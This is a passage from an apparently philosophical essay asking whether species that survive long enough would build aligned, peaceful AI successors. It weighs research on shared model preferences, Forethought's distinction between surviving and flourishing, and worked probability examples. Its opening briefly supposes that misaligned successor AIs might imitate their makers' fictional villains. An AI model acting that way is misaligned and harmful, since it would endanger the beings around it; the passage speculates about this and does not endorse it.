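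But all of Nadaf's versions began as one model, so they are not independent of one another. *Utility Engineering* suggests that the similarity it found comes from overlapping training data, and two civilizations that never met would have no data in common. Nadaf's experiments leave open whether AI systems learn their reckless characters from their makers' writing. If they do, a misaligned successor might behave like its parent civilization's own villains, and so inherit something from that civilization without inheriting its values.

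Even AI systems built by people may be alike only superficially. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models each wrote 20 essays on any subject they liked, and different models tended to produce similar essays. But when the models were given tools and free choice of what to do, different models chose different tasks. A successor's actions matter more to its neighbours than its essays, so this is somewhat of a reason to doubt that all AIs develop in the same direction. AIs built by separate civilizations could still make the same errors if something common to all training, such as rewarding success, leads to them. Bostrom says that we don't understand the mechanisms well enough to tell whether this happens.

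### Surviving is not flourishing

Inferring that a long-surviving species will build peaceful successors assumes that the ability to avoid disaster is a sign of good character. Forethought's 2025 essay *Introducing Better Futures* distinguishes *Surviving*, the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of the future's value this century, from *Flourishing*, how good we should expect the future to be if we do survive, as a share of the best we could feasibly achieve. The essay suggests that the chance of survival is above 80%, but that the future would be less than 10% as good as it could be. A civilization might therefore be very likely to survive and still fall far short of the best future it could achieve.

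Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) shows how a world's risk of catastrophe might be related to the value of its future. In its example, a world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. The risk of catastrophe is 2% if it is well run and 38% if it is badly run, and it would achieve 19% or 1% of the best feasible value, respectively. If someone prevents a catastrophe, the world they saved has a 95% chance of being badly run and an expected value of only 1.9% of the best feasible.

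We can use the same numbers for species that survive without a rescue. Out of a hundred worlds of each kind, 98 well-run ones and 62 badly run ones survive, so 61% of the survivors are well run. The survivors' expected flourishing is 12%, compared with 10% before we knew they had survived. If the worlds faced the same risks ten times over, 99% of the survivors would be well run, but their expected flourishing would still be only about 19%.

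Even this modest connection depends on safety and good values going together. If a species' risk depended only on its competence, the quality of its future depended only on its kindness, and competence and kindness were unrelated, we could infer nothing about flourishing from survival. A harsh and efficient tyranny could avoid war for a million years. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* counts a permanent global totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe even if nobody goes extinct, but an astronomer observing a species under such a regime would classify it as a peaceful survivor.

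Species that avoid war through fear or force resemble the rescued worlds in Forethought's example, because their members were willing to fight and something other than goodwill stopped them. Better deterrence and policing let more of the warlike species survive, so we can learn less about a species' values from its survival.

### Can a species cooperate that widely without caring?

However, competence and kindness may be related. Trammell, whom Forethought credits with the point about rescued worlds, discusses efforts to widen the range of beings that people care about. If these efforts succeeded, there would be fewer wars. They reduce the danger only by making people care about more beings, so the worlds they save are mostly good ones.

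Two leaders with nuclear weapons can frighten each other into restraint. Deterrence won't work if a million people can each end civilization, as Sotos feared biotechnology might allow, because someone who wants to kill everyone isn't afraid of retaliation. The species then has to watch all its members constantly or have hardly any who wish the rest harm. Watching everyone is difficult, and somebody has to restrain the watchers. Rules also hold better when people would follow most of them unobserved. A species that survived such a period without mass surveillance would probably have a great deal of goodwill, and an aligned successor would keep it.

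This seems the most promising way to defend the inference, but it explains only why members of a species would care about each other. Humans have cooperated well enough to avoid nuclear war so far, but they kill about 200 million chickens a day. Forethought observes that much of our moral progress happened because mistreated groups could protest, strike and persuade, which chickens can't do. Developers might also design digital minds that never complain about their treatment. A young species living near a powerful successor would have about as little bargaining power as chickens do.

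Soares is more hopeful about humans. Our concern for others has widened as our power and knowledge have grown, and he doesn't expect our distant descendants to be cruel even to aliens too weak to fight back. The values a species would endorse on reflection may also be kinder than its behaviour. If humans would be ashamed of factory farming after enough thought, their aligned successor might have no factory farms. Forethought is less sure that more reflection would lead people to agree. Even if people start with similar views, slight differences in how they reflect could lead them to very different conclusions if they reflect for long enough.

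In the earlier example of a thousand species facing a moderately hard alignment problem, prudent species built 238 aligned successors. If half of those species kept the peace out of goodwill, and half of that group extended their goodwill to strangers, about 60 of the successors would be peaceful in the way Sagan hoped. If wide cooperation does require wide concern, and both shares are nine in ten, about 190 would be.
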